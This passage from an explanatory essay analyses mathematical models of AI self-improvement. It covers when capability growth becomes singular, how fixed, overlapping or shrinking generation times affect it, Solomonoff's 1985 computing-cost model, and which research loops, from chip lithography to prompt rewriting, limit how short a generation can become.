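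Growth is super-exponential under a weaker condition, that f(A)/A grows without limit as A increases. The function A log A meets this condition because log A has no upper limit, but it fails the integral test. With u = log A, the integral of 1/(A log A) becomes the integral of 1/u, which is log u and also has no upper limit. The equation for u is du/dt = u, so u grows exponentially and A grows as A(0)^(e^t), provided that A(0) is above 1. If we square the logarithm, the integral becomes that of 1/u², which is finite, so there is again a singularity.

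| f(A) | How A grows | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| constant | t | No |
| √A | t² | No |
| A | e^t | No |
| A log A | double exponential | No |
| A log A log(log A) | triple exponential | No |
| A (log A)² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | Yes |
| A^1.2 | 1/(t* − t)^5 | Yes |
| A² | 1/(t* − t) | Yes |
| e^A | −log(t* − t) | Yes |

The table gives the shape of each curve and leaves out constants. Adding further logarithms produces quadruple exponentials and so on, none of which reaches infinity in finite time. Raising the last logarithm to any power above 1 brings the singularity back. Moravec had noticed the same pattern and wondered about the limit of the series.

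Many people call all growth of this type hyperbolic, since power laws with p above 1 give hyperbolic curves. Ord prefers the wider term "singular growth" because the other singular curves look different. With f(A) = e^A and time measured in years, capability rises so late that A is only about 17 one second before the blow-up, compared with more than 30 million for A². With A (log A)², capability grows faster than any hyperbola, but less of the growth falls at the very end.

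The integral covers all levels of capability, so the shape of f over a limited range cannot determine whether the integral is finite. Weak returns in one range can delay a singularity without preventing it, as long as f stays positive and returns at higher levels are strong enough. For the same reason, a measured r above 1 implies a singularity only if the power law holds far beyond the measured range.

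### Is the gap a knife-edge?

Economists call exponential growth a knife-edge solution of dA/dt = kA^p because it requires p to be exactly 1. On this view, anyone who expects gains to accelerate should expect a singularity, since a returns exponent drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being exactly 1. Double exponential growth, which comes from dA/dt = kA log A, looks even less likely, because A log A grows faster than A but slower than any higher power of A.

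Ord replies that this argument depends mostly on assuming a power law. Someone who does not know what form f takes should give A log A some probability, and it could arise naturally if the two factors have different causes. For example, if A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because they benefit a little from one another's work, then their total contribution is proportional to A log A. Ord later found that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had reached the same form by the same reasoning in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec. Kurzweil thought it more plausible than a power above 1 because it avoids infinity, which he found hard to reconcile with a finite world. He also believed that long-run data on computing already showed double exponential growth.

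The reply is only partly convincing, because A log A is also a special case in which the power of A has to be exactly 1. If duplicated work lowered the power to 0.99, growth would eventually fall behind every exponential, and if it rose to 1.01, there would again be a singularity. Ord concedes that diminishing returns of either kind could easily push f out of this narrow range.

People could also keep p close to 1 by intervening. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep growth roughly exponential by slowing AI research when it seems too fast and speeding it up when it seems too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed restrictions during the COVID pandemic. Governments could also deliberately aim for steady growth. In either case, the odds of a random draw landing near 1 would be irrelevant, because people would be adjusting p.

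How much the boundary at p = 1 matters also depends on how far growth continues. With p = 1.001 and an initial growth rate of 100% a year, capability becomes infinite after a thousand years, but it reaches a million times its starting level only five weeks earlier than an exponential would. With p = 1.2, it reaches that level nine years earlier than an exponential would. Near p = 1, the exact value of p determines whether capability ever becomes infinite but has little effect on how long the first millionfold increase takes.

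If feedback loops ran continuously, Ord would treat growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity as little more than an interesting footnote. He gives it much more weight because real feedback loops run in steps, and when the steps have a fixed length, even f(A) = A² produces a double exponential.

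## Accelerating gains in fixed steps

Suppose a system with capability A gains f(A) in one pass of the feedback loop, and every pass takes the same time T. If A(n) now stands for capability after n passes, then

A(n + 1) = A(n) + f(A(n)).

Ord points out that this sequence cannot reach infinity at any particular pass, however fast f grows. Each gain is f of the current capability, so if capability is finite before a pass, it is still finite afterward. Since the starting value is finite, capability is finite after any finite number of passes. The laboratory completes at most t/T passes by any date t, so capability is finite on every date.

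The proof requires only that f give a finite gain for every finite capability, so it applies even to f(A) = e^A. Starting from 0, the smooth equation dA/dt = e^A reaches infinity at t = 1. The stepwise sequence runs 0, 1, 3.7, 45 and about 3 × 10^19, and the next value has about 14 billion billion digits. Every value in the sequence is finite, even though Ord describes its growth as a tower of exponentials that gains a level with every pass.

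### A square law in steps

A slower rule shows the contrast better. Take dA/dt = A², with A = 1 at the start and time in years. The solution is A = 1/(1 − t), which is infinite after one year. In steps of length h, the laboratory keeps the rate it had at the start of each step until the step ends:

A(n + 1) = A(n) + hA(n)².

With steps of a tenth of a year, capability goes from 1 to 1.1, then to 1.221. It reaches about 6.1 at the end of the year, when the continuous curve goes to infinity. It is about 16,000 after a year and a half and 26 million one step later. With steps of a full year, the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442.

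| Length of step | After half a year | After one year | First passes a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (smooth curve) | 2.00 | infinite | just before year 1 |
| 0.001 years | 2.00 | 193 | year 1.01 |
| 0.01 years | 1.97 | 30 | year 1.08 |
| 0.1 years | 1.80 | 6.1 | year 1.6 |
| 1 year | 1.00 | 2 | year 5 |

Shortening the steps raises the value at the end of the first year without limit, but the value is finite for every step length above zero. A laboratory's step length is how long its research takes, so the curve is an approximation of the steps. The gap between the rows is therefore not an error to be reduced by shortening the steps, as it would be for a mathematician using steps to approximate the curve.

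The yearly sequence grows doubly exponentially. Each value is the previous value multiplied by one more than itself, so the number of digits roughly doubles with every pass. More generally, if f(A) is proportional to A^p with p above 1, the logarithm of capability eventually grows by a factor of about p per pass. Fixed steps also slow growth that would not reach infinity in finite time even if it were continuous. The rule A log A gives a double exponential in continuous time, but in fixed steps it grows only about as fast as the factorials 1, 2, 6, 24, 120.

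Doubling times shrink in both a continuous power law and the yearly sequence, so shrinking doubling times alone don't distinguish the two. If we draw a smooth curve through the yearly sequence, the doubling time is a year in the first pass, 0.36 years in the third and 0.09 years in the fifth, and it halves with every pass after that. In a continuous power law, each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant ratio, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. This does not happen in the yearly sequence, because each pass contains about twice as many doublings as the one before but still takes a year.

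### What the steps do to a forecast

The square law accelerates much faster than most estimates for AI research suggest. A milder case is the laboratory whose first six-month pass brings a 50% gain, with a returns exponent p of 1.2. The gain per pass is 0.5 × A^0.2, where A is measured in multiples of the starting level. It rises from 50% in the first pass to just over 100% in the eighth.

| Multiple of starting level | Smooth curve | Six-month steps |
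|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 years | 2.5 years |
| 1,000 | 4.6 years | 6 years |
| 1 million | 5.8 years | 8 years |
| 1 billion | 6.1 years | 9.5 years |
| Infinity | 6.2 years | never |

The choice of model makes little difference up to the first tenfold increase. But capability on the curve later rises from a thousand to a billion in about a year and a half, while the laboratory takes three and a half years to cover the same range. That is a large difference for anyone who has to prepare. Growth in steps is still fast, since the pass ending at nine and a half years multiplies capability by 24.

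Ord warns against taking comfort from the lack of a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace, and Ord thinks this alone would introduce many of the dangers.

### When a smooth curve will do

A smooth curve approximates stepwise growth fairly well when A changes little during each step, so the proportional growth rate, f(A)/A, multiplied by the step length T should be well below 1. The microphone in front of its loudspeaker meets this condition as long as the volume rises only slightly with each step.

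With exponential growth, the growth rate f(A)/A is constant, so a curve that fits well at the start fits equally well later. If f(A)/A stayed below some fixed level, capability could grow no faster than an exponential and would never reach infinity in finite time. Singular growth does reach infinity, at the blow-up date t*, so its growth rate must exceed every level before then. The product of growth rate and step length therefore passes 1 at some point before t*, however short the fixed steps are.

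For a power law, the growth rate at time t is 1/((p − 1)(t* − t)), so the product reaches 1 when the time left before t* is T/(p − 1). With p = 2, that is one step before the blow-up date. With p = 1.2 and six-month steps, it is two and a half years before, when the curve has reached 91 times the starting level and the laboratory has reached 36 times. The curve is therefore a poor guide to the laboratory's progress for the last 40% of the time it covers, when nearly all of the growth occurs.

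*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows how discrete steps become a continuous curve. It starts with an "improvement operator", a rule that takes a system's capability, computing, data, energy and capital at one update and gives its capability at the next. It then shrinks the time between updates, Δt, to zero. To get a differential equation, it assumes that the gain per update equals Δt × F, where F is the rate of improvement, plus an error that becomes negligible compared with Δt. This means that an update that takes half as long must produce roughly half the gain.

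They also assume that F is locally Lipschitz, meaning that it has no sudden jumps and its slope is limited over any limited range of capability. In the basic model, they assume that extra resources never slow improvement. These are ordinary conditions, and A² satisfies them. The assumption about Δt is much stronger. A laboratory that gains 50% in six months would also have to gain about 0.27% in a day and use that improvement in its research the next day, and the same would have to hold by the hour and by the minute.

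For the continuous equation, Jafari and colleagues prove that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if its rate of increase is at least aA^p, with a above 0 and p above 1. They omit the discrete-time versions of their theorems for brevity, but this theorem cannot have one for fixed steps. Their proofs that capability stays finite do carry over to fixed steps if f never falls as capability rises. The laboratory then uses the lower rate from the start of each step throughout that step, so capability in the stepped model never exceeds the continuous curve, which limits it at each date.

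### Overlapping research

AI research does not divide neatly into separate generations. Many teams and AI agents work at once, starting and finishing at different times, and some of their improvements are in use while a long training run is still going on. Ord concedes that some feedback loops have no clear generations. If the no-singularity result depended on everyone waiting for the same release date, it would barely apply to real laboratories.

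Suppose six teams each take six months to produce an improvement, and they start a month apart. The laboratory now improves every month, and the staircase has smaller steps. But the team that finishes in July began in January with January's systems, so July's gain depends on capability six months earlier. Adding more teams makes the steps smaller still without shortening that delay. With very many teams, we get the smooth equation

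dA/dt = f(A(t − T)).

This equation appeared earlier with constant proportional gains, where the delay only lowered the growth rate. With accelerating gains, the delay also prevents a singularity. The proof is the same as for fixed steps, with periods of length T in place of passes. During the first period, the rate of increase depends only on capability before the start, which is finite, so capability rises by a finite amount. The same holds for each later period, because its rate depends only on capability in the period before it. Only finitely many periods fit before any date, so capability is finite at every date.

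For example, let dA/dt = A(t − 1)², with capability at 1 throughout the year before the start. It grows to 2 after one year, 4.3 after two, 13 after three and 78 after four. The yearly steps gave 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 over the same four years. As with constant gains, the overlapping process is slower because its average delay is longer.

Mathematicians have nevertheless found equations with a constant delay that reach infinity. *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) surveys several such results, including one by Eremin, Ishiwata, Ishiwata and Nakata in which the delay itself causes the singularity. These results do not contradict the proof, which applies only when the rate depends entirely on the past. An equation with a constant delay can reach infinity only if present capability also affects the rate.

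Even then, the immediate effect has to be strong enough to produce a singularity. Suppose half of the feedback acts at once and half after a year, so that dA/dt = A(t) × A(t − 1). Without the delay, the growth rate would be A². With it, the second factor is finite throughout each year, so growth within the year is at most exponential. Starting from 1 as before, capability reaches about 15 after two years and 8,400 after three, but it never becomes infinite. If we change the powers to A(t)^1.2 × A(t − 1)^0.8, which still add up to 2, there is a singularity again, because the immediate part now has accelerating returns by itself.

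### Improvements with almost no delay

A small amount of immediate feedback is enough if its returns accelerate. Let 99% of the square law act after a year and 1% at once:

dA/dt = 0.99 A(t − 1)² + 0.01 A(t)².

After four years, capability is about 110, compared with 78 when all the feedback takes a year. Half a year later, it is infinite. The immediate part contributes almost nothing at first, but it grows with the square of current capability and eventually becomes much larger than the delayed part.

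Real improvements do not divide so neatly into immediate ones and slow ones. A more realistic model gives them a whole range of delays. Appleby and Patterson (2017), in *Blow-up and superexponential growth in superlinear Volterra equations*, study an equation of this kind, in which the rate adds up the effects of all past work since the start:

dA/dt = ∫ w(t − s) f(A(s)) ds, taken from s = 0 to t.

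Here w(a) is the weight given to work of age a. Appleby and Patterson assume that w is continuous and that w(0) is above zero, so work begins to have an effect immediately. Then, if f(A) = (1 + A)^p, A reaches infinity at a finite date for every p above 1. This holds however small w(0) is, however the weights are spread over longer delays, and even if human researchers add improvements at a rate that does not depend on AI.

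A range of delays does make singular growth somewhat harder. Without delay, the condition for a singularity is a finite integral of 1/f(A). In this equation, if f is increasing, the condition is a finite integral of 1/√(A f(A)). For power laws, the threshold is still p = 1. But f(A) = A(log A)² produces a singularity without delay but not here, because the integrand becomes 1/(A log A), whose integral is infinite. For a function very close to A log A, Appleby and Patterson find that capability eventually grows roughly like e^(ct²), with c = w(0)/4, instead of as a double exponential.

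They also quote a more general theorem by Brunner and Yang, which allows w to fall to zero as the delay does. If w falls like some power of the delay, however high, (1 + A)^p still produces a singularity when p is above 1. Very quick improvements can therefore be extremely rare without preventing the singularity. It disappears if work has no effect at all until some minimum delay has passed, because the argument by periods then applies.

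Brunner and Yang's proof shows how the singularity returns. They mark the dates at which the solution reaches R, R², R³ and so on, for some number R above 1. The time between successive dates shrinks towards zero, and capability reaches infinity at a finite date if these times have a finite sum. As growth speeds up, a growing share of it comes from the improvements with the shortest delays. The process has no fixed step because, for any delay, there are improvements with a shorter one.

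A long average delay does not prevent capability from reaching infinity in finite time. *Memory-induced blow-up solutions and their dynamical transitions in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) sets the rate of improvement equal to a weighted sum of past capability, raised to the power p. The weights fade exponentially with age. Capability reaches infinity for every p above 1, however slowly the weights fade. If the average delay is ten years, for example, only about 1% of the weight falls on the last five weeks, but that is still enough. Ichida's later paper adds that this model never has a singularity when p is at or below 1.

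The spread of delays changed the growth rate only modestly when proportional gains were constant, but when gains accelerate, the shortest delays can determine whether there is a singularity. The overlap objection is right that separate generations are a simplification, but overlap alone does not justify the smooth curve. Ruling out a singularity requires assuming a minimum delay that applies to every improvement, or at least that the improvements without one do not have accelerating returns of their own. The smooth curve continues to infinity only if some improvements have no minimum delay and their returns keep accelerating at every level of capability, even while slower work such as pretraining lags behind.

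The second assumption is hard to accept literally, since even a change to a few lines of software takes time to write and run. But a very short minimum delay has little practical effect. If the square law ran in steps of one second, capability would follow the smooth curve fairly closely until about half a minute before the curve reached infinity, by which point it would have risen almost a millionfold. How much the steps slow an intelligence explosion therefore depends on how long the quickest effective loop takes and whether that time shrinks as the systems improve.

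## When each generation is shorter than the last

A laboratory whose systems keep getting faster may finish each pass of the feedback loop in less time than the one before. Suppose T(n), the duration of pass n, halves each time, so that the first pass takes two years, the second one year, and the third six months. The tenth pass then ends about a day and a half before the end of year four, and the twentieth about two minutes before. Every pass ends before that date, so infinitely many fit into four years. When all passes take the same time, a singularity is impossible because only finitely many can finish before any given date, but that argument does not apply here.

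Here it is the durations that form a geometric sequence, whatever capability does in the meantime. If each pass takes q times as long as the last, with q below 1, all of them together take

T(1) / (1 − q).

If each generation takes half as long as the last, the total time for an endless series of generations is twice the length of the first. If each is 10% shorter than the last, the total is ten times the length of the first, and if each is 1% shorter, it is a hundred times. The total is finite for any constant percentage reduction.

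But durations can also shrink towards zero too slowly for their total to be finite. Suppose pass n takes 1/n years. The third and fourth passes together take more than half a year, and so do the next four, the next eight, the next sixteen and so on, so the total grows without limit. It grows very slowly, with the first thousand passes taking 7.5 years and the first billion taking 21.3. If pass n takes 1/n² years instead, infinitely many passes take only 1.64 years. For the same reason, Moravec's equations had a singularity when computer speed rose with the square of knowledge, but not when it rose only in proportion to knowledge.

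### Two conditions for infinity

Ord proves a theorem that covers all these cases. When capability grows in steps of varying length, growth is singular exactly when

- the durations, T(1) + T(2) + T(3) and so on, add up to a finite time, and
- the gains in capability, pass by pass, add up to infinity.

He calls the first the Zeno condition and the second the boundlessness condition. The first is named after the Greek philosopher who divided a journey into infinitely many stages, each shorter than the last.

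Capability exceeds every finite level before a finite date if and only if the durations of the passes add up to a finite time and the gains add up to infinity. Both conditions are necessary. If the durations add up to infinity, only finitely many passes end before any given date, so capability is still finite then, as it is with fixed steps. If the gains add up to a finite amount, capability never exceeds the starting level plus that amount. Together, the conditions are also sufficient. Because the gains add up to infinity, some pass takes capability above any given level, and that pass ends before the total time is up because later passes also take time.

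Neither condition can compensate for the other. If the passes in Chalmers's example of halving gains also halved in length, the laboratory would complete infinitely many of them in a finite time and still gain only about 21%. A laboratory that starts at 100 and adds 10 in every pass would reach infinity at the end of year four if its passes took two years, one year, six months and so on, but it would grow only linearly if its passes were all the same length.

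Ord shows how sharp the division is with two extreme cases. In the first, pass n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies capability by 2^A, where A is the capability before the pass. In the second, pass n takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to capability. The first case has no singularity, because its durations add up to infinity. The second has one, because its shrinking gains add up to infinity while its durations have a finite sum.

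However, the theorem concerns only whether capability ever becomes infinite, and on any practical timescale the first case grows far faster. If the unit of time is a year and both cases start at a capability of 1, then after slightly more than two years the first has completed four passes and its capability is a number with 620 digits, while the second's is about 3.1. The second case takes about a hundred years to reach its singularity, and halfway there its capability has risen by only 69.

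Ord gives a smooth version of the model for research that overlaps instead of running in separate passes: dA/dt = f(A(t − T(t))), where the delay T(t) changes with time. A singularity again requires the delay to shrink to zero fast enough as the blow-up date approaches.

### When the steps follow a hyperbola

Shrinking passes can bring the staircase and the smooth curve back together. Suppose capability starts at 1 and doubles in each pass of the four-year series. It reaches 2 at the end of year 2, 4 at the end of year 3 and 8 after three and a half years. All these points lie on the curve

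A(t) = 4 / (4 − t),

which is the solution of dA/dt = A²/4, a power law with p = 2. The staircase never falls behind the curve by more than a factor of two, all the way to the blow-up date.

When capability rises by a constant ratio per pass and the durations fall by a constant ratio, the points at the ends of the passes lie on a power-law curve. Suppose each pass multiplies capability A by the same factor and takes time proportional to 1/A^s, so that a positive s means better systems finish their passes sooner. The gain in each pass is then proportional to A, and dividing it by the duration gives a rate of increase proportional to A^(1 + s). The curve therefore has p = 1 + s.

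A returns exponent of 1.2 can thus describe two different laboratories. In one, gains are constant, and passes become 13% shorter with every doubling of capability. In the other, passes always take six months and the gains get larger. The smooth equation is a good model of the first laboratory right up to the blow-up date, but it fails for the second as that date approaches. Anyone who uses a smooth power law with p above 1 as a forecast therefore has to argue that passes will keep getting shorter, not just that each one will achieve more.

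### Why doubling time does not settle it

Doubling time falls if passes get shorter or if the gain from each pass gets larger. Two laboratories could both have a doubling time of 24 months in the first pass, 12 in the second, 6 in the third and 3 in the fourth. The first laboratory could double capability in each pass, with passes that take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months. The second could take 24 months for every pass and multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256.

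If both patterns continued, the first laboratory would reach infinity after four years. By then the second would have completed two passes and reached 8 times its starting level. After eight years it would be at 32,768 times that starting level, and it would never reach infinity. Yet the two laboratories would have the same doubling time on each pass.

Ord concludes that a doubling time shrinking towards zero is a useful sign of super-exponential growth, but that only the generation time can show whether growth is singular. The two times are easy to confuse because they shrink together when the gain per generation is constant.

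### Solomonoff's falling computing costs

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, explicitly modeled how AI researchers could speed up their own improvement. He asked how long it would take to get from AI with the capacity of the whole computer science community to AI with many times that capacity. His answer depended on the price of computing, which he assumed halved every four years.

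Let c be the size of the community, counting people and machines together, with c = 1 at time zero. Let x be the amount of computing that a dollar buys, also 1 at time zero, and let R be the rate of spending on AI researchers. The first equation is

dc/dt = Rx,

so the community grows faster when money buys more computing. The second is

d(ln x)/dt = kc,

where k is (ln 2)/4, or 0.173 a year. With c fixed at 1, this gives the usual halving of prices every four years. With c = 2, prices halve every two years.

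The two equations combine into one. The second can also be written as dx/dt = kcx. Multiplying by R and replacing Rx with dc/dt gives R dx/dt = kc dc/dt, and integrating from time zero gives R(x − 1) = k(c² − 1)/2. Substituting this into the first equation leaves

dc/dt = k(c² − 1)/2 + R.

For large c, the squared term dominates, so this behaves like a power law with p = 2. The community reaches infinity in finite time for any positive R.

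The date depends on annual spending. R = 1 means that one year's spending, at time-zero prices, would buy machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff estimated that this would take ten thousand machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, and he set time zero at the point when they would cost $100 million in total.

| R | Spending per year | Solomonoff's infinity date | Exact integration |
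|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | $10 million | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | $1 million | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

His published dates are about a tenth of a year too late, but this doesn't affect the argument. Cutting the budget to a hundredth lengthens the wait by a factor of less than five, because falling prices eventually let even a small budget buy a great deal.

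Solomonoff used the middle case for his forecast. He guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost perhaps $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. He expected that price to fall to $100 million in about forty years, with the infinity point 11 years later. "Infinity is a bit high", he conceded, but he thought a hundredfold increase in those 11 years very likely. In his equation, the community doubles in 5.3 years, grows tenfold in 9.8 years, and reaches a hundredfold increase six weeks before the infinity point.

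He also warned that infinities in science usually mean an equation has stopped being valid. He thought the most critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. Each earlier fall had needed a new technology, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he had only faith, based on past performance, that more would follow those already in sight.

The second equation also assumes that researchers never duplicate each other's work and that ideas never get harder to find (λ = 1 and β = 0 in Jones's equation). Solomonoff even suspected that a machine n times as large would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share information far more completely than human colleagues can. Ord points out that Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a computer chip can do, has needed ever more labour and capital to continue.

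These equations don't include a generation time either. Cheaper computing immediately adds researchers, who immediately make computing cheaper. Suppose new machines start work, and new prices take effect, only at the end of each year. With R = 0.1, the community is about 8 times its original size after 11 years, when the smooth equation reaches infinity. It passes 100 times its original size in year 14. Nothing in Solomonoff's model would shorten these yearly steps, because its researchers become more numerous but not faster.

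### The four-year series

Later writers often present Solomonoff's argument as the series of two years, one year and six months, as Ord does. The series simplifies the 1985 model, which did not include it, started from a halving time of four years and gave no single date. Ord adds that the argument works as well in steps as in continuous time if the generation time is explicit and shrinks to zero.

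The series appears in "Staring into the Singularity", an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who announced it on an internet mailing list (*Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, 1996). Hutter (2012) quotes the passage in *Can Intelligence Explode?* and calls the principle Solomonoff's law. In the passage, computing speed doubles every two years because researchers spend two years working on it. If the researchers are programs, they do the same two years of work in one year once their computers are twice as fast, then in six months, then in three. From their own point of view, each doubling still takes two years, so they experience ordinary exponential growth without end, while a person outside sees it all happen in four years. Hutter asks whether anyone inside would notice an explosion if everything around them sped up equally.

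Two days before announcing the essay, Yudkowsky had used the same argument against the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had suggested that becoming smarter might get harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer to make each improvement. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, replied that a recursive Moore's law would overcome any task, however its difficulty grew. But this assumes the point in dispute, since the series requires every doubling to take the same two years of work. If each doubling needs 80% more work than the last, it takes only 10% less time, and the total rises from four years to twenty. If the work more than doubles each time, each doubling takes longer than the last and there is no singularity.

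Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, later objected that the doubling time of computer hardware had not changed in proportion to the number of people working on it over the previous half-century. He argued that no one would expect twice as many researchers next year to make hardware improve twice as fast. This was an informed impression rather than a measurement, and he asked other readers for figures. The objection counts against Solomonoff's second equation, in which the number of researchers determines the rate of progress. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's version, in which the same researchers think faster, although factories and experiments would have to speed up with them.

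Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, answered that the passage illustrated positive feedback and was never a technical argument for it. He did not find the scenario plausible, since nothing justified an endless series of doublings or the assumption that AI researchers would have exactly human abilities. But he thought it pessimistic, because it counted only gains in speed, not in intelligence.

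The series also shows that a limit on capability may barely change the date. Mitchell Porter asked how long the process would take if speed could rise only a millionfold, or twenty doublings. In *COMP/MISC*, Porter (1997) calculated that the researchers would experience about forty years. He started the series at one year and got a total of almost two calendar years. If the first doubling takes two years, the total is about two minutes short of four years.

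But the twentieth doubling would take two minutes, and in that time the researchers would have to design, manufacture and install new computers. Suppose no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings still take 3 years and 10½ months, and the other fifteen take a month each, so the millionfold increase comes after a little over five years. The one-month minimum removes the singularity but delays the millionfold increase by only about 13 months.

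### A floor under the generation time

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Each kind of improvement probably needs some minimum time, however good the system working on it. A minimum generation time rules out singular growth, just as fixed steps do.

This example uses more moderate numbers than the four-year series. A laboratory's first generation takes 26 weeks. Each generation raises capability by 10% and takes 10% less time than the last, down to a minimum of one week. The table compares this laboratory with one that makes the same gain per generation but always takes 26 weeks. It uses 52-week years.

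| End of year | Passes completed | Length of the next pass to finish | Capability | Capability if every pass takes 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 26 weeks | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 21 weeks | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 4 | 17 weeks | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 weeks | 2.14 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 weeks | 4.18 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 40 | 1 week | 45 | 2.59 |
| 6 | 92 | 1 week | 6,430 | 3.14 |

At the end of the second year the two laboratories are level, although one is on course for an explosion. That laboratory takes 250 weeks, or about 4.8 years, to complete the 31 generations before it reaches the one-week floor. Its capability is then 1.1³¹, or roughly 19, times the starting level. After that it completes 52 generations a year, so its capability grows by a factor of 1.1⁵², or about 142, each year. This growth is very fast, but it is exponential because its rate is constant.

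Without the floor, the durations would add up to 260 weeks and capability would become infinite at the end of year 5. The floor takes effect only ten weeks before that date, so a model without it is exactly right for more than 95% of the time to the predicted singularity.

### Human speed, machine speed and a plateau

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through phases like these. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace, which is 21% a year in the worked case. As AI takes over more of the work, research approaches machine speed, the generation time falls, and growth is super-exponential. Once the generation time stops falling, growth settles into a much faster exponential, which in the same case multiplies capability by 142 a year. Finally, capability approaches some upper limit and levels off.

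In practice the transitions between phases would be more gradual than in the example, where the generation time stops falling all at once. Ord notes that the growth rate would rise more and more slowly as the generation time approached its lower limit. A super-exponential curve that fitted the early acceleration would therefore stop fitting before the acceleration ended.

The middle phases also depend on constant proportional gains, an assumption Ord finds quite plausible. If each pass added a fixed amount of capability instead, growth at the floor would be linear. If the proportional gain rose with capability, growth would keep accelerating even at the floor.

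The standard way to add a ceiling is to subtract a term that is tiny at first and grows with the square of capability:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K.

Here K is the ceiling, and the proportional growth rate is k(1 − A/K). This rate is almost k when capability is far below the ceiling, half of k at half the ceiling, and zero at the ceiling. This is logistic growth, which follows an S-curve. Suppose K is a million times the starting level in the worked case. Capability passes a tenth of the ceiling about halfway through year 7, when the proportional growth rate has fallen by only a tenth. It reaches half the ceiling around the end of year 7, and 99% of it eleven months later.

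Many limits could act as the ceiling. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict every chaotic system. Ord also lists limits that a system could reach sooner. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same computing power. Some subjects may have too little data for a system to learn them well. A system might also become too large and complex to improve easily long before it is optimal. For this reason, he criticises discussions that assume an explosion would end in something close to perfect rationality. Two explosions that began with different systems might end at different levels.

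A low ceiling on capability can prevent the machine-speed phase. If capability could rise only to ten times its starting level, the laboratory in the worked case would level off before its generation time fell to one week.

The length of the floor matters much more when the ceiling is high. The next table varies only the floor, with gains and reductions both still at 10%.

| Floor | Floor reached | Capability then | Growth per year afterwards | Passes a million |
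|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | – | – | just before the end of year 5 |
| One day | after 5.0 years | 117 | about 10¹⁵ times | after 5.2 years |
| One week | after 4.8 years | 19 | 142 times | after 7.0 years |
| Four weeks | after 4.2 years | 5.6 | 3.5 times | after 14 years |
| 26 weeks | at the start | 1 | 1.21 times | after 72.5 years |

For the first four years, the laboratories with minimum generation lengths of a day, a week and four weeks make the same gains, and their generations shorten at the same rate. A forecaster could not tell from this whether a millionfold increase was one year away or ten, because that depends on how short a generation can eventually become.

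## How short a generation of AI research can become

A laboratory runs many feedback loops at once, and Ord puts their lengths at anywhere from seconds to decades. These loops improve different things, and one that takes seconds can run out of improvements long before a slow one finishes its first pass, so the existence of short loops doesn't necessarily mean that a generation of AI research can be equally short.

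### From lithography to prompts

The slowest loop involves improving the machines that make chips. The most advanced factories print circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and Ord gives designing a successor to this method as an example of a loop that takes decades. A successor could give every later AI system more computing power. But even if AI did the design work quickly, engineers would have to build and test the new machines, and chipmakers would have to install them in factories.

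Chip design is faster because it uses factories that already exist. A better design can make a chip do more of the calculations that neural networks need, but the chip still has to be manufactured, tested and installed, so a pass takes months even if the design takes no time. The gains run out once designers have made the most of the existing manufacturing process. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* adds that chip fabrication or the expansion of electricity grids, rather than intelligence, might set the pace of AI progress.

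Pretraining also takes months. Training a leading AI system took about three months in 2025, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson. Each pass through this loop trains a new network from the beginning, so it can change almost everything about a model. The loop's most likely limit is data. Developers improve their data by selecting the best of the internet and paying experts to record how they solve problems, but Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that such methods only extract quality from existing human work. Above the human level, AI would have to create better data from scratch. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, partly because reinforcement learning can already produce data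 of higher than human quality.

In reinforcement learning after pretraining, a model attempts tasks, and the training process adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. A round can't end until its attempts finish. If an attempt takes a working day, fifty rounds that each build on the last take at least fifty days, even if the laboratory runs a million attempts in parallel. Rounds could therefore get longer as models learn longer tasks, unless the models also work faster. Much of the recent progress has come from tasks with answers a computer can check, and Ord thinks performance may plateau where no such check exists.

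At the fast end, a system can rewrite its own prompts and tools in seconds. Ord doubts that this could go far while the model itself stays the same. If the first rewrite brought a 10% gain and the gains then halved each time, as in Chalmers's example, a thousand rewrites would make the system only about 21% better at research. It would then have to wait months for a new model to improve much further. Counting each rewrite as a generation gives a generation time of seconds, but capability growth over a year depends far more on the wait for the new model.

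Ord offers no measurements to support this doubt. A quick loop could produce a singularity by itself only if its passes shortened fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time and its gains added up to infinity. If the gains soon run out, as he expects, the slower loops determine how fast AI improves.

### The part that faster researchers cannot shorten

Each generation contains some work that AI can speed up and some time that it cannot. If people would need a time L for the work, AI does it s times as fast, and the rest takes a fixed time F, then

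T = L/s + F.

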